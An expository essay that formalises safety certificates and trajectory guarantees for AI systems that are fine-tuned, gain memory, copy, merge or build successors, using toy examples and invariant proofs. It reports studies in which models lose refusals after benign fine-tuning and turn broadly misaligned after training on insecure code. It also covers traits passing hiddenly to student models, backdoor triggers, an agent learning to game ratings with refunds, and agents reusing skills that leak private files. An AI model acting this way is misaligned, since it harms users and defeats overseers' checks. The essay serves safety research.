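# Safety guarantees for AI systems that change, copy themselves, merge and build successors

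## Certificates, changes and descendants

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a supported claim that the system will stay within a stated limit, such as not helping anyone build a weapon or not moving money without a person's approval. Developers and outside evaluators support such claims with tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and, much more rarely, mathematical proof. Nearly all of this work examines one system at one time, but the system then changes. Engineers train it further on new data (fine-tuning), users give it memory and tools, and it launches copies of itself. Developers also average its weights, the learned numbers inside a model, with those of another model, or use it to help build its successor.

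*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, describes the resulting gap, in which evaluators examine one specific artifact before release but no mechanism exists for evaluating its derivatives before people use them. The worry predates today's systems. For *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed the DeepMind researcher Ramana Kumar, who said that the total effects of a self-improving agent "will include the effects of actions made by its descendants". Creighton concluded that nobody can know the first agent is safe without understanding every child agent that might come from it. Much of the theory concerns ways to meet this demanding standard without examining each descendant individually.

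### Terms and notation

A *system state*, written $s$, is everything about an AI system that fixes its behaviour at a given moment: weights, code, prompts, memory, tools and permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, locates an agent's state in its parameters, its context window (the text in front of the model), retrieval stores, knowledge graphs and memory that several agents share. An evaluation of the weights alone therefore covers only part of $s$. This shortfall is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), while only four come with safety evaluations specific to the agent.

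For systems that can modify themselves, the state must also include how the system learns. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes such a system in terms of five components: the hypotheses it can represent, its update rule, the layer that decides which self-edits to accept, its memory and its reward signal. Two agents that behave identically today can respond differently to a later correction because their update rules differ.

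A *specification* is the statement of what counts as safe, and $S$ is the set of all states that meet it. The specification stays fixed while the system changes, because otherwise anyone could make an unsafe system count as safe by editing the specification.

A *snapshot certificate* is a supported claim that one state meets the specification, $s \in S$. To go further one needs a list of the changes that the rules allow. These are the *permitted transformations*, $T$: updates, copies, merges and the creation of successors, where a *successor* is a new system that an existing system builds, trains or launches. The *descendant set* $\mathrm{Desc}(s)$ contains every state that any number of permitted transformations can reach from $s$, including $s$ itself (zero transformations). A merge takes several systems as input, and its result belongs to $\mathrm{Desc}(s)$ as soon as one of those inputs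 does. A *trajectory guarantee* is then a supported claim that

$$\mathrm{Desc}(s) \subseteq S.$$

A *lineage* is a system, its descendants and the links of descent between them. The *certified class* $C$ is the set of states that a certificate covers. For a snapshot certificate, $C$ is $\{s\}$. For a trajectory guarantee, $C$ must contain every descendant and no unsafe state: $\mathrm{Desc}(s) \subseteq C \subseteq S$. A class is *closed* when no permitted transformation leads out of it. Every such claim also rests on assumptions. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) includes these in its definition of a certificate, which pairs a condition that someone has checked, for a stated range of systems or histories, with the premises needed for the guarantee to follow from that condition.

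One of those assumptions is that changes outside $T$ do not happen, or that somebody stops them. A *gate* is a procedure that accepts or refuses each proposed change before it takes effect. Wang and colleagues define permissible self-modifications this way, as the edits that the system's own control layer or an external interlock allows. A company can run a gate only while it keeps its weights private, because strangers can alter their own copies of published weights. A guarantee for open weights must either include in $T$ every change that anyone can make to the file, or cover only the people who follow the rules.

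A toy system makes the notation concrete. It has two settings, tool access $a$ and human review $m$, each a whole number from 0 to 3. At $a = 0$ the system only produces text; at $a = 3$ it runs code and acts on outside services. At $m = 0$ nobody looks at its work; at $m = 3$ a person approves each action in advance. The system is safe when tool access is at most the level of review:

$$S = \{(a, m) : a \le m\}.$$

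Ten of the sixteen states meet this specification. A snapshot certificate for the state $(1, 2)$ requires one comparison. The trajectory guarantee for the same state can't be evaluated until someone specifies $T$. Operators might be allowed to raise tool access by one level, or to reduce review when reviewers are scarce. If two such systems may merge, a rule must determine the merged system's $a$ and $m$. Each of these choices can change the descendant set of $(1, 2)$.

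### Four kinds of change

*Growth* alters a system in place. Fine-tuning is the best-documented form, because public repositories keep records of it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, with 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links from parent to child. Of the links it analysed from text-generating parents, 22,928 were fine-tunes. Many new fine-tunes also share a base family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen family was the base of 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

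An AI system can improve while its weights stay the same, and an audit that compared only the weights would miss the change. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts and corrections from its own work in an external memory. With Mistral Large as the model, its success rate was 2.6 times that of a version with a fixed store of reference text. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found persistent memory in five command-line agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and none in five others, most of which exist only to run benchmarks. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the model writes its own lasting instructions, which load into the system prompt of later sessions.

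*Splitting* turns one running system into several. Cadotte's standing example is a coding agent that may copy itself so that several agents can share a large task. A new copy starts with the same instructions and notes as its parent but may change them later, so the copies are identical only at the moment of copying. Splitting has become routine in at least one laboratory. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI in September, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. These are loose measures of splitting because they include many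 agents that people started directly, as well as sub-agents launched by other agents.

*Merging* makes one system out of several. In the simplest case developers start from a common base model with weights $\theta_0$, take models with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ fine-tuned from it, and add up the differences with chosen coefficients $\alpha_i$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

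*From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 150 papers on model merging and related methods. Cebrian's data contain 11,594 merge links from text-generating parents, about half the number of fine-tune links. Commercial developers also merge models, mostly checkpoints (saved stages) of a single training run. For example, the released base model of SK Telecom's A.X K2 is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A merged model's performance can be sensitive to the mixing coefficients. In one run recorded in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a merge of two trained models with coefficients 0.25 and 0.75 solved 12 of 50 validation tasks, while a merge with coefficients 0.30 and 0.70 solved 5. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but the difference is a reason to doubt that testing one merge can certify a similar one.

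Agents can merge their memories as well as their weights. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a design in which agents serving different users pool reusable experience but keep each user's preferences separate. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), agents of different kinds write to and read from one repository. Both are research designs, and neither paper measures how common pooled memory is in deployed products.

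*Succession* is the use of one system to build the next. In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to The Rundown AI's account of the November report, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours by October, up from 23% in March. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so the rise could reflect better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Interviews with OpenAI's researchers are more relevant to descent. The researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Anthropic's own index, which is partly based on ratings by its model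 Claude, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

### What counts as a descendant

The trajectory guarantee is only as good as its definition of descent. The narrowest workable definition follows the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, had annotators count a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then adds training, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) or merging. Shared architecture or code did not count. Annotators can apply this rule quickly, but it entirely misses Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra. The widest definition would count every system that would have turned out differently had $s$ been different. It would miss no descendants, but it would probably also include most models trained on recent web text.

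A usable rule lies between them. A state $s'$ is a direct descendant of $s$ if a person or system carried out a transformation listed in $T$, with $s$ as a chosen input, and produced $s'$. The input may be the weights of $s$, its memory, outputs collected from it, or its work as a builder. Repeating this step gives more distant descendants.

A fine-tuned copy counts as a descendant on any of these accounts. A student model trained on the system's outputs should count too, although it receives none of the system's weights. Cai and colleagues classify this training, called distillation, as a form of model fusion alongside weight averaging. Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody chose to transfer. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reviews experiments in which a student picked up a behavioural trait of its teacher from number sequences or code that did not refer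 to the trait. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved alike.

A model's resemblance to its teachers can remain detectable in later models built from it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined Dream-7B, whose instruction data included responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5. After that training, Dream-7B's answers were closer to those of both teachers. The shift was still measurable in four later models built from it, although one of the four had since received more OpenAI outputs. Dream-7B thus descends from models at two rival companies, but it was built without passing through either company's gate.

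A later model's web data may happen to contain the system's outputs. The rule does not count this model as a descendant, despite the causal link, because nobody chose $s$ as an input and no gate could have refused the step. That exclusion seems acceptable for an unrelated developer, at least for hidden traits, since their transfer depended so much on a shared or similar base. It is a poor exclusion when a developer's next model starts from the same base as the old one and trains on web data containing a lot of the old model's text. That developer should list the channel in $T$ and treat the next model as a descendant.

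The sub-agent from another vendor is a fairly simple case, though it looks like the hardest. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical Claude agent that a user asks to speed up a home internet connection. The agent spawns seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a GPT-based service, and a cluster of cheap Qwen agents probes the routers. Suppose the Claude agent launched the Qwen agents. Their weights come from Alibaba, but a system's state includes more than its weights, and the Claude agent supplied the prompt, the task and the permissions. Each running Qwen agent therefore descends from both the Claude agent and Alibaba's model. The GPT-based service was already running when the copies consulted it, so it is a partner in an interaction rather than a descendant, though the interaction can still do harm.

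Applying the rule requires evidence of which systems descended from which, and public records are incomplete. About 60% of the vision-language models in Cebrian's data have no recorded parent, although Cebrian notes that many such models reuse an existing text model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) stresses that similarity between two models does not establish that one derives from the other. It proposes a test based on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its own training data, which gives a clue to the direction of descent.

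### Descent or identity

Descent is a better basis for a guarantee than identity because a parent can have many children and a merged child can have many parents. A guarantee based on identity would follow a particular AI only while it remained the same AI, and identity cannot branch. If all seventeen copies are the original Claude agent, then they are also identical to one another, which is false once they hold different notes and permissions. If none of them is the original, the guarantee lapses at the moment of copying, just when there are more systems to worry about. The harm a descendant causes also doesn't depend on whether it counts as the same agent. The notation does need to distinguish states, but comparing their contents is enough for that.

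Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that the law needs thick identity too, because human principals will not always control their agents, so the law will have to give AIs incentives directly, and penalizing the wrong AI deters nothing. This is a good argument about liability, which concerns whom to sanction after a harm. A trajectory guarantee limits which states can arise, and one can set those limits without first dividing the system into agents.

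Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, challenges the guarantee itself, arguing that almost every substantive claim about a superintelligent system, including the claim that it must be aligned, assumes that something persists while the system's features change. A system that can rewrite its evaluators, its self-model and the tests that identify it as one system undermines that assumption. Perrier models updating, discriminating and self-representing as linear operators $\hat U$, $\hat D$ and $\hat R$ on a space of system states. Identity is unconditional only if some non-trivial projector $\Pi$, which marks out the features that make the system what it is, commutes with all three operators ($\hat U \Pi = \Pi \hat U$, and likewise for $\hat D$ and $\hat R$). If no such $\Pi$ exists, identity depends on a frame that somebody imposes from outside.

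Descent does not require a persisting self, but it still needs a fixed specification and a trustworthy record of which state came from which. Perrier observes that people supply continuity for ordinary software from outside, through source control, deployment pipelines, cryptographic attestation and institutional records. A trajectory guarantee can rely on these too, as long as no transformation in $T$ lets the system rewrite them.

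## Why a certificate for one state does not cover its descendants

Suppose an evaluator examines a system in state $s$ and certifies that it meets the specification. The developer then fine-tunes the system, or the system adds a page of notes to its own memory. The certificate does not carry over to the result, for these reasons:

1. The evidence behind a snapshot certificate supports a claim about the state examined, $s \in S$.
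2. Some permitted transformations change the behaviour that the specification concerns.
3. Nothing in the certificate restricts which permitted transformations people or systems will apply to $s$.
4. Therefore the certificate does not support the claim that $\mathrm{Desc}(s) \subseteq S$.

A certificate for one state does not support the claim that its descendants are safe, although they may all be safe and someone may have other grounds for believing so. In the toy system, the state $(1, 2)$ is safe because tool access is below the level of review. If operators may raise tool access one level at a time, the next state is $(2, 2)$, which is also safe, and the one after that is $(3, 2)$, which is not. The comparison that certified $(1, 2)$ remains correct, but it contains no information about how often anyone may raise tool access.

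A certificate can come with conditions, for example that it applies only to a particular weights file and system prompt. Such conditions make the certificate lapse when the system changes, but they do not prevent the change or extend the certificate to the new version.

The certificate is decent evidence about systems that differ slightly from $s$ only if small, ordinary changes leave safety-relevant behaviour roughly the same, and experiments since 2023 show that they often don't. Testers already generalise from the prompts they tried to prompts they didn't try, but generalising to a slightly altered system requires this additional assumption.

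### Harmless data, fewer refusals

The best-studied case is refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after the fine-tuning, and used GPT-4 to score the responses for harm from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on a second instruction dataset, Dolly, had a somewhat smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses.

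Those models are now old, but the effect persists in newer ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The training data came from five harmless datasets. Three are collections of instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two cover narrower tasks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Each run lasted only 200 steps. Most runs used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The paper reports how many of 288 harmful requests each version complied with.

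Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Nearly all of these increases followed training on the instruction datasets, and no MedQA run raised compliance that much. Among the seven models in the main experiment, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, with a median rise of 22 points. Training all the weights raised compliance more than LoRA did, taking Llama-3.1-8B from 0.7% to between 53% and 84%.

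But the type of data only roughly predicted the outcome. Training on GSM8K left refusals intact in seven of the eight models but raised compliance in the eighth, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some LoRA runs kept their refusals and others lost them, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. In those cases, an evaluator who knew the original model, the data and the training settings would still not have known whether the resulting model had kept its refusals.

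Cao and colleagues also fitted simple classifiers, called linear probes, on each original model to detect harmful requests from its internal activations. They then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But at the last token before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals retained a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused.

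*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that audio models still detected harm but stopped refusing. An evaluator who certified only that a model's activations distinguish harmful requests would have been right about all 138 versions, including the Ministral-8B version that complied with 92% of those requests.

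### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give alarming answers to unrelated questions. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The figure was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

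In their control experiments, models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not develop the problem. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, say for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters more than their content. This makes proposed updates harder to screen, because the same code can be harmless or damaging depending on the request around it.

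*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the damage from narrow training varied considerably between questions, and that a model's activations before the training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So examining $s$ can give some information about a descendant, at least when the examiner knows which change is coming, but the issuer of a snapshot certificate normally doesn't know that.

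### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering training data gives only limited protection because of *subliminal learning*, the hidden transfer of traits from teacher to student described earlier. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students of well-behaved teachers.

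A more realistic version trained the student on the teacher's written reasoning about school mathematics problems. Even after the researchers removed the teacher's wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned, about 8% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and a simple case shows the idea. Teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small training step $\varepsilon\Delta$ that reduces some loss $L$, where $\Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which may have nothing to do with $L$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student minimises squared error with a small learning rate $\eta$, its first step is approximately $\eta\varepsilon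 J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

$$\Delta \cdot (\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, which also reduces $L$, unless the teacher's step had no effect on the imitated outputs ($J\Delta = 0$). The argument only works if the student and teacher start from the same weights, which fits the finding that the effect depends on a common base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other, but they reportedly share an initialisation.

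The theorem covers one small training step, whereas a real fine-tuning run takes many, and the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained open models on number sequences from teacher models instructed to love a particular animal. The preference passed to the student only at intermediate sizes of the LoRA add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1. They studied harmless preferences rather than misalignment, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether their explanation covers the GPT-4.1 results.

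The fragility is less reassuring for testers than it might seem, because the behavior can also disappear when the prompt changes. One student, trained with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt. With the standard prompt of its own model family, Qwen, it did so in 0.9%, so someone who tested it only with the Qwen prompt would have missed the behavior.

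### Agents that change through use

All of these changes were training runs, which somebody has to start, but agents that learn from their own work change without one. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that summarised strategies from its past attempts at software problems and consulted them later. They gave it requests for malicious code before it had any memory and again after three rounds on a standard benchmark of real software bugs. Its weights stayed the same, but its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with the accumulated strategies in its context, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

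A change to how an agent organises its work can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let an automated search improve a coding system's workflow for 20 rounds, judging it only on programming performance. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and combined them. With this seemingly harmless change, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which for malicious requests was often the more dangerous one.

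The decline can be gradual or sudden. Models that trained on data they had generated became gradually less safe over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for dozens of rounds, then deteriorated sharply at round 60. According to its logs, it had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The researchers used only ten test queries at each point, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

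Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied how harmful behavior that an agent learns in one task can cause damage in a later one. Their agents saved procedures from past work as reusable "skills". The researchers alternated malicious tasks with related benign ones, wiped everything except the skill library, and then set three benign tasks in a new session. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm during the benign tasks in the new session. In one example, an agent had learned to install a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and it did so again when a later user asked only for the standard setup.

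Exposure to malicious tasks caused most of this harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced those tasks with benign ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that a coding agent lost nearly half its refusals after ordinary software work, but the two teams measured different things. Shao and colleagues gave the changed agent malicious requests, while Mao and colleagues checked whether their own agent did harm on benign ones. An agent can become much easier to misuse without starting to cause harm on its own, so a specification has to make clear which of these it forbids.

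### If most changes are harmless

Many of the changes in these experiments did no measurable damage, but that does not justify carrying certificates over by default. A car's safety inspection stays valid when the owner replaces the radio because mechanics understand cars well enough to know that radios don't affect brakes. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge about fine-tuning, as OLMo-2-13B's response to training on school mathematics illustrates.

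A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. All 24 of the MedQA versions kept their refusals. If these were independent draws from the runs that a developer might carry out, a true failure rate of up to about 12% would still be compatible with the record at 95% confidence. The versions come from three runs on each of eight models, so they are not independent, and the real uncertainty is larger. Small risks also accumulate. If each change has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 changes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

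Changes are also selected, not drawn at random. Attackers look for changes that do damage. Even without an attacker, a method that keeps whatever improves task performance can favour unsafe changes, as the workflow search did.

The objection does contain a good idea. If someone can show that a set of changes preserves safety wherever they apply, the developer can permit only those changes. The result is a trajectory guarantee, because the evidence about the changes extends the guarantee to later states, which the original certificate could not do.

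### Recertifying after every change

The natural remedy is to check each new version. This works if no change takes effect until its check has ended and the check never passes an unsafe state. Every state that runs has then passed the check, so every reachable state is in $S$. It is hard to meet both conditions with a reasonable amount of resources.

Let a change take effect at time $t_e$ and its check end at time $t_c$. The new version acts without a certificate for an *uncertified interval* of length

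$$\max(0,\; t_c - t_e).$$

If a changed system keeps running while it waits for its test result, no certificate covers what the new version does in the meantime. Pausing until the result arrives removes this gap. Shao and colleagues tested their customer-service agent every ten rounds. At that frequency, an agent that learns a bad refund rule just after one test can apply it for almost ten rounds before the next test can detect it.

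Finding the problem later may be too late to undo the damage. An operator can restore last week's version of an agent, but cannot take back money it has sent abroad or weights it has published. Any successors the bad version launched in the meantime keep running after the operator withdraws it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review, notes that rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. For robots, waiting for checks before deployment cannot remove this risk entirely, because some checks require the new version to move in the real world. Each such trial also takes robot time and supervision, and wears down the robot.

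Waiting also has drawbacks for purely digital systems. An agent that updates its memory after every ten-minute task and then waits for an hour-long evaluation spends six sevenths of its time idle. It could keep working with the old memory, but then it would not benefit from what it had learned, and unexamined updates would pile up. Copies multiply the work because each one gathers its own notes, and a merge of two certified models is another new state to examine. If an update repairs a serious flaw, checking the update first leaves the flaw in place for longer, and a legal duty to recertify does not remove this trade-off.

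Checking only the part that changed takes less work than rechecking the whole system. Mao and colleagues built a system that inspects each skill when the agent saves it and again when a later task retrieves it. On one agent, OpenClaw, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut completion of benign tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that protects useful steps more carefully recovered most of the loss, with 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. The remaining harm shows that the checks still let some unsafe skills through.

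A test rerun after a change can also miss what changed. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, so a developer who reran a standard refusal test could approve a model that recommends murder in casual conversation. They also produced models that misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the user's message. Wang and colleagues object more generally to relying on repeated behavioural tests, because passing them today does not show that the system will still respond to correction tomorrow.

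Their own evidence is slight. In a small synthetic task, they compared a learner that stopped at a fixed training budget with one that continued past it. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the same corrective training then helped the second learner about 12% less. Both gains were only around half a percentage point, and the uncertainty was far larger than the difference between them. The worry is still reasonable. As a partial remedy, Cloud and colleagues suggest that evaluators may need to examine where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves. The misaligned students in their experiments would have been easier to suspect from the teacher's identity than from the numbers it produced.

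### A specification strong enough to cover successors

Perhaps the certified property was too weak. An evaluator could instead certify that a system behaves well and will only ever build successors that do the same. A certificate for one state would then seem to cover the whole lineage.

It would, and the reason is that such a certificate already is a trajectory guarantee. Leave merges aside for the moment, because their results also depend on the other systems involved. Let $S^*$ be the largest subset of $S$ that no permitted transformation leads out of. If $s$ is in $S^*$, then so is anything one change away, and anything one change away from that, so every descendant is in $S^*$ and therefore safe. Conversely, if every descendant of $s$ is safe, then $\mathrm{Desc}(s)$ is itself a subset of $S$ that no permitted transformation leads out of, so it lies inside $S^*$. Hence

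$$s \in S^* \iff \mathrm{Desc}(s) \subseteq S.$$

The left-hand side looks like a snapshot certificate, but the two sides are the same claim.

The stronger certificate also needs evidence about which changes are permitted. In the toy system, suppose the only permitted change is to raise tool access by one level, up to the maximum of 3. Of the ten safe states, only the four with full review, $m = 3$, belong to $S^*$, so $(1, 2)$ does not. If operators withdraw permission to raise tool access, $(1, 2)$ joins $S^*$, although the state itself has not changed. An evaluator therefore cannot determine whether $(1, 2)$ is in $S^*$ by examining that state alone.

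Wang and colleagues define a property of this stronger kind. They call a self-modifying agent *teachable* if it can still absorb new human information, including corrections, after any sequence of permissible self-modifications. They therefore want auditors to examine the range of learners the agent could become, as well as its current behaviour.

Specifications that mention only the successors a system builds leave a gap, because people can also change the system itself. A model might build its successors carefully and still stop refusing harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes it on Alpaca. Even a well-meaning builder can make mistakes with its successors. For example, it might filter a successor's training data, as Cloud and colleagues did, and find that this is not enough.

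### Freezing the system

The remaining option is to forbid change. If no transformation is permitted, then $\mathrm{Desc}(s) = \{s\}$, so the snapshot certificate covers every descendant. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that an algorithm can give lasting certification only to systems that have stopped evolving. His argument rests on an undecidability theorem, which rules out any single procedure that works for all systems but does not rule out proofs about particular designs.

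Freezing can be effective. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, agents with a fixed skill library caused almost no harm in the new session. But the freeze has to cover the whole state, and people often use "frozen" to mean only that the weights are fixed. The refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent fell by 45 percentage points even though its weights were frozen. Some evaluators have begun to test for this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, compares models with and without accumulated memory.

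A frozen system may still be able to launch successors that vary, even though its own state stays fixed. A complete freeze must therefore remove its permission to build or start them.

Freezing an agent has considerable drawbacks. A frozen agent can't learn from experience, which raised the completion rate on benign tasks in 15 of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations. And if someone finds a dangerous flaw after release, the operator can only leave it in place, shut the system down, or fix it and create a state that the old certificate does not cover.

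## Invariants and the set of reachable descendants

A developer who lets an AI system change needs a safety guarantee that covers every descendant the system could produce, and there may be far too many to list. Computer scientists have long faced the same problem with programs that can run forever. Their standard solution is to find a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) traces this solution to work that Robert Floyd began in 1967.

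For an AI system in state $s$, this means finding a class $C$ of states such that:

1. $s \in C$.
2. For every $x \in C$ and every $t \in T$ that applies to $x$, the result $t(x)$ is also in $C$.
3. $C \subseteq S$.

The trajectory guarantee $\mathrm{Desc}(s) \subseteq S$ then follows by induction, as it did for $S^*$. The starting state is in $C$, and each change leads from one state in $C$ to another, so every descendant is in $C$ and therefore safe.

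Membership of $C$ is an *inductive invariant* because it holds at the start and each permitted transformation preserves it wherever it holds. A plain *invariant* only has to hold in every reachable state. The inductive kind is useful because condition 2 covers lineages of any length but only requires checking single changes. If a change has several possible results, as when fine-tuning runs differ only in their random seed, every possible result must lie in $C$. For a merge, condition 2 must hold for every permitted combination of inputs.

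*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents (2025)* applies this style of reasoning to agents that rewrite how they learn. A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough data from any source, a learner will with high probability come close to the best predictor available to it. A self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a single fixed bound limits the capacity (roughly, the richness) of the whole family of predictors that its modifications can reach. The paper proposes a gate that accepts an edit only if it clears a validation margin and leaves capacity under a cap, which makes staying under the cap an inductive invariant. The theorem addresses whether the agent can still learn, a much narrower question than whether it does harm.

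### Why a true invariant can fail the induction

A property can hold in every reachable state and still fail condition 2, because that condition also covers states the system never reaches. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives a small example. A program starts with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. At each step it adds the old value of $x$ to $y$ and adds 1 to $x$, so $y$ runs through 1, 2, 4, 7 and so on, and $y \ge 1$ always holds. But the state $x = -1$, $y = 1$ also satisfies $y \ge 1$, and one step from there gives $y = 0$. The property therefore fails condition 2, even though the program never reaches that state.

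The remedy is to prove a stronger property, which logicians call *strengthening* the invariant. Every step preserves $x \ge 0$, and $y$ cannot fall while $x \ge 0$, so the induction succeeds for the class of states with $x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 1$.

In Bradley's other program, each step replaces both $x$ and $y$ with $x + y$. Neither $x \ge 0$ nor $y \ge 1$ passes on its own, but the two pass together, because $x + y \ge 1$ whenever both hold. An evaluator who tried to prove safety properties one at a time could therefore fail to prove any of them, even though they all hold.

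Lamport gives an example closer to a group of agents with a shared memory. Each of $N$ processes reads a shared counter, which starts at 0, and later writes back the value it read plus one. When all have finished, the counter is at most $N$. Induction on this bound alone fails because the bound allows a state in which one process is still running and has the number $N$ in its private notes, so its next write would make the counter $N + 1$. That state can't arise, and Lamport rules it out by adding to the invariant that no process waiting to write holds a number larger than the count of finished processes. The proof therefore needs a fact about each process's private notes, even though the safety claim concerns only the shared counter.

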